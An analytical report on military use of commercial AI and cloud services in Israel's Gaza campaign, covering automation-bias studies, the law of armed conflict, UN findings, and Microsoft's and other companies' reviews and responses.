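The experiments closest to Israel's case found the opposite of what Khlaaf would expect. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, researchers built a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

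Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when they saw more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. For example, people who know they are in an experiment, with no lives at stake, may be more careful than officers on a long shift in a war.

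American cadets were also fairly resistant to bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

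In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, though some of those people may have been confident in their first answer. The rates of automation bias were low partly because the AI was often right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials in which it was wrong, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%.

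Kahn and colleagues also doubt early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on Lavender's suggestions. They think the officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main problem was a policy set by senior officers, and training junior officers to be more sceptical would not have fixed it.

Shereshevsky worries more about volume than about automation bias. He argues, as a theoretical point, that a human process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Officers could examine every target properly and still strike far more often than before.

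Participants in both military experiments were told when advice came from an AI. The commercial tools in AP's account are used earlier, to produce translations or search results that may end up in a human analyst's report. An officer who distrusts algorithms might trust that report without knowing that it relies on a machine-translated call. Neither experiment tested for this, although a commercial model would be most likely to affect a strike this way.

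## The charge of unlawful warfare and the companies' answers

In her second sentence, Khlaaf claims that the warfare was unlawful, that it was unethical, and that technology companies helped enable it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because an army can fight unethically within the law, and a company can make unlawful attacks easier without committing an offence itself.

By Khlaaf's safety standard, using an unproven model in decisions about killing would be wrong even if every strike were legal, which may explain why she might call the warfare "unethical". The Israeli military told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. AP reported no figures from the military to support this. Better figures would help, but people would still disagree about how much risk to civilians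 is acceptable, whereas the law has more definite tests.

### The rules for attacks

OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, sets out the main rules in *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024). Under the principle of distinction, an army may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians. It must do everything feasible to verify a target, and when in doubt it must presume that a person or building is civilian. A building counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

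Proportionality limits attacks on legitimate targets too. An army may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio, so lawyers can disagree about the same strike. The principle of precaution requires an army to take all feasible steps to protect civilians, such as using a smaller bomb or giving a warning. These obligations still apply when the enemy breaks the rules by hiding among civilians.

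None of this depends on whether the army uses AI. If software correctly identifies a militant and an officer destroys a crowded apartment block to kill him, the strike may still be disproportionate. If a mistranslation leads to a civilian's death, the strike may still be lawful, provided the officers did everything feasible to verify the target. AI matters most to the duty to verify targets. An army that knows its translation software makes mistakes, and strikes without having anyone check the original call, will struggle to argue that it did everything feasible. The Israeli military's rule that an Arabic speaker must review translations therefore matters legally, and so does whether officers follow it.

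### What UN bodies found

OHCHR examined six strikes on Gaza between 9 October and 2 December 2023. It verified 218 deaths in four of them and received reports of at least 94 in the other two. In the Ash Shujai'yeh neighbourhood of Gaza City, about nine 2,000-pound bombs destroyed 15 buildings and reportedly killed at least 60 people. The Israeli military said it had killed a Hamas commander there. OHCHR answered that the presence of one commander, or even several fighters, does not turn a whole neighbourhood into a military objective.

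OHCHR was inconsistent about how sure it was. It wrote in its introduction that Israel "may have failed" to follow the rules in these six cases, but concluded in its analysis that the evidence "strongly indicates" systematic failure across the campaign. Its standard of proof was reasonable grounds to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's. Asia News Network (2024) reported that Israel's mission to the UN in Geneva called the analysis "factually, legally, and methodologically flawed".

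The case against these strikes rests mainly on the size of the bombs, how crowded the areas were and the lack of warning in five of the six attacks. It has little to do with AI. OHCHR cited an article about Lavender in a footnote to its criticism that the military treated civilian officials as targets, but it did not trace any of the six strikes to a commercial model.

Seven months after Khlaaf's comment, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded on reasonable grounds, in *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025), that Israeli authorities and forces had committed genocide and were continuing to do so. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, and the commission thought this was the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The Israeli Foreign Ministry told reporters that Israel "categorically rejects" the findings and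 that they relied entirely on Hamas falsehoods, according to the Times of Israel. Israel had refused to cooperate with the commission or let it into Gaza, so the commissioners worked without the military's account of its decisions.

Khlaaf had serious support for the word "unlawful" when she used it in February 2025, because OHCHR had published its analysis eight months earlier. But neither OHCHR nor the commission is a court, and she stated as fact a claim that OHCHR had made more cautiously and that Israel disputed.

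### When a supplier is complicit

The commission assessed only the Israeli state's legal responsibility, but it recommended that other states make sure companies within their jurisdiction are not helping to commit genocide, and investigate and prosecute any that may be.

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, accused companies by name in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025). As a special rapporteur, she is an independent expert and does not speak for the UN as a whole. She drew on more than 200 submissions and put her allegations to more than 45 companies and other bodies, 18 of which replied. According to passages quoted in Computer Weekly, she wrote that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner Alphabet gave Israel "virtually government-wide access" to their cloud and AI technologies. She also wrote that Microsoft and others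 stepped in when the military's internal cloud overloaded in October 2023. Israel's mission in Geneva called her report "legally unfounded, defamatory, and a clear abuse of her office", according to DigiBanglaTech's *Corporate Complicity*.

How much a supplier has to know depends on the kind of responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty, a company that sells into a war should investigate how its customers use its products and whether that use causes harm. If it is linked to abuses, it should use its influence to stop them or consider leaving. Ignorance is a poor excuse under this standard, and Albanese stresses that making such checks does not absolve a company either.

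Criminal law requires more. An accomplice must have made a real contribution to the crime, and courts have used different tests for the accomplice's state of mind. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required an accomplice to know that the help would assist the crime, but not to want the crime to happen. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is harder to prove against a supplier that only wants to be paid. That court can try only individuals, so it could in principle try a Microsoft executive but not Microsoft itself.

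Albanese cites the trial of executives at the German chemical company I.G. Farben after the Second World War as a precedent. The trial also shows that a supplier's guilt can depend on what it knew. The judges convicted some of the executives of other crimes, but acquitted those charged over the supply of poison gas to the death camps because the prosecution had not proved that they knew what it was for. A British court had already convicted two men from another supplier who did know. De Tommaso (2025), a law lecturer at Middlesex University, thinks that prosecuting companies or their executives over Gaza is possible, but that its limitations may make other routes more effective.

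Nothing published so far proves that anyone at Microsoft knew its services were assisting a particular crime. But a company that could plead ignorance in 2023 would find that harder after the news reports of 2025. A coalition of legal and human rights groups has tried to make it harder still by sending Microsoft a formal notice in late 2025 about its contracts' alleged contribution to atrocity crimes. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) records that the coalition sent a second warning on 7 December 2026, the evening before the company's annual meeting.

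Khlaaf did not say "complicit". She said "enabling", which is a weaker charge because a company can enable something without knowing about it.

### Microsoft finds "no evidence"

In February 2025 Microsoft declined to comment on AP's investigation and did not answer its detailed written questions. Mednick and colleagues noted that in its 40-page report on responsible AI for 2024, Microsoft promised to measure and manage the risks of generative AI but did not mention its military contracts.

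On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the Israel Ministry of Defense software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It had also given Israel emergency help in finding hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft's internal reviewers and an outside firm, which Microsoft did not name, had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

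Microsoft's failure to find evidence is informative only if its review was likely to find any that existed. The company conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that the company did not tell AP whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military. AP's account of how officers used Azure came from an intelligence officer, and interviews with Microsoft's staff might not have produced a similar one.

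Microsoft also said there was "no evidence" that the ministry had broken its terms of use. As AP paraphrased them, the terms forbid customers from using Microsoft's products to inflict harm in any way the law prohibits. On that reading, a customer could use Azure to prepare a lawful air strike without breaking the terms. Microsoft's claim that there was "no evidence" of harm is therefore much stronger than its claim about the terms.

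Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but said it was hard to reconcile with events on the ground. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, was struck that a company was dictating terms of use to a government at war. She told Biesecker and colleagues that this was like a tank manufacturer telling a country what it could use the tanks for.

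### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

The next reports were much harder for Microsoft to answer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call into Unit 8200's use of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

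They reported that Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit then began to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there. It had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Several sources said the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

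Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. The archive also often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said colleagues searched it for an excuse when they lacked a good reason to arrest someone. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

This is better evidence of enabling than anything AP had in February. Sariel turned to Microsoft because the military's servers could not hold so much audio. But one source said it would have been much cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers, so Microsoft may only have made the archive possible sooner. The evidence is also more about storage than about AI models, the subject of Khlaaf's comment.

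Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were so unaware. He said nobody told them exactly what the files were, but they knew that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it sent +972 Magazine another statement denying that Microsoft was helping, or had ever helped, it store or process data.

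### What the reviews could show

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the Guardian's allegations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement that Microsoft had not worked with it on storage.

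Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* put the review's result more strongly than Smith had. It reported that the review had determined Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith's wording did not specify which parts of the Guardian's report the company accepted.

The method explains some of his caution. Microsoft and Covington did not look at anything the ministry had stored, because the company treats customers' content as private. They relied on Microsoft's records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These might show that a unit rented a huge amount of storage and bought a speech-to-text service, or that an engineer wrote to a colleague about phone calls. They would not show what was in a call or, in most cases, whether an analyst used it to choose a target. Smith thanked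 the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access.

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's factual findings "remain the same" as in September. The rest of the summary is mostly about procedure. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances outside the United States, and regular reviews of how its policies apply as conflicts develop. It also promised more training for employees and a way for them to raise concerns anonymously.

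The summary does not resolve AP's question about targeting. Microsoft described the Guardian's allegation as the storage of calls obtained through mass surveillance, and reported no finding on the sources' claim that the archive had helped to plan air strikes. It neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 claim that there was "no evidence" of its products being used to target or harm people. Any evidence about targeting that Covington may have found in the company's emails is not public.

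Microsoft also left out a change of management. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, stepped down after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) relays a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. This is relevant to what the company knew, because staff in Israel may have understood things that executives in the United States did not. EFF complained that outsiders should not have to infer the connection between his departure and the investigation. Days before the news, EFF had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings.

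Disabling the services probably did not destroy the archive. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft still supplies the ministry. According to Globes, the ministry wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

### The employees' objections

Some of Microsoft's workers had objected long before any of these reviews. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, wants the company to end all business with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired one of its organisers, the engineer Hossam Nasr, in October 2024 after he helped hold an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Hours before Microsoft released the May 2025 statement, the group sent it a letter with 1,515 employee signatures, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People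 in Gaza?*. Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt" and said that the company had not engaged with the group during its review. The group demanded the full report behind the statement.

In August 2025 protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes and staged a sit-in at Smith's office. Nasr told KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that the September decision was "validation that direct action works". But Microsoft had opened its review before the encampment, and Smith credited the Guardian. The protests may still have influenced what the company did with the findings.

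Investors also pressed Microsoft. According to the briefing *Risky Business*, 59 shareholders filed a proposal in July 2025 asking for a report on whether the company's human rights checks worked. Together, their shares were worth more than $80 million, a tiny fraction of the company.

The employees mainly object to how little Microsoft cut. The Canary reported that when the company published its final summary, No Azure for Apartheid said it contained "no meaningful update" and accused Microsoft of cutting a single service to a single unit while helping surveillance in other ways. The group understates the cut, since Smith referred to several subscriptions and to both storage and AI, but it is right that the decision covered only part of the relationship. Microsoft said in June 2026 that it still provided the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. In the documents leaked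 in January 2025, translation was the largest part of the military's AI consumption.

### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI said less than Microsoft. It told both +972 Magazine and AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, and did not answer the magazine's questions about what it knew of the military's use of its products. Because Microsoft was the seller, OpenAI's statement could be true even if Israeli soldiers used its models, which OpenAI did not deny.

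The military began buying GPT-4 while OpenAI's terms still prohibited military use, but that ban may never have applied to a customer who came through Azure. Microsoft says that its own terms bind the ministry, and those allow sales to armed forces. OpenAI removed the ban in January 2024 and began to allow "national security use cases that align with our mission". It still told customers not to use its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. Translating a phone call that helps an analyst find a target could fall under either the permission or the prohibition, and OpenAI has not said publicly which applies.

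Google made a similar change in February 2025, the same month as AP's investigation. Mednick and colleagues reported that the company had deleted a commitment not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. Google and Amazon were already supplying cloud and AI services to Israel under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the US government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The limits Anthropic wanted would still have allowed much of what AP described in Israel, where the people under surveillance were Palestinians and officers made the final decision to strike.
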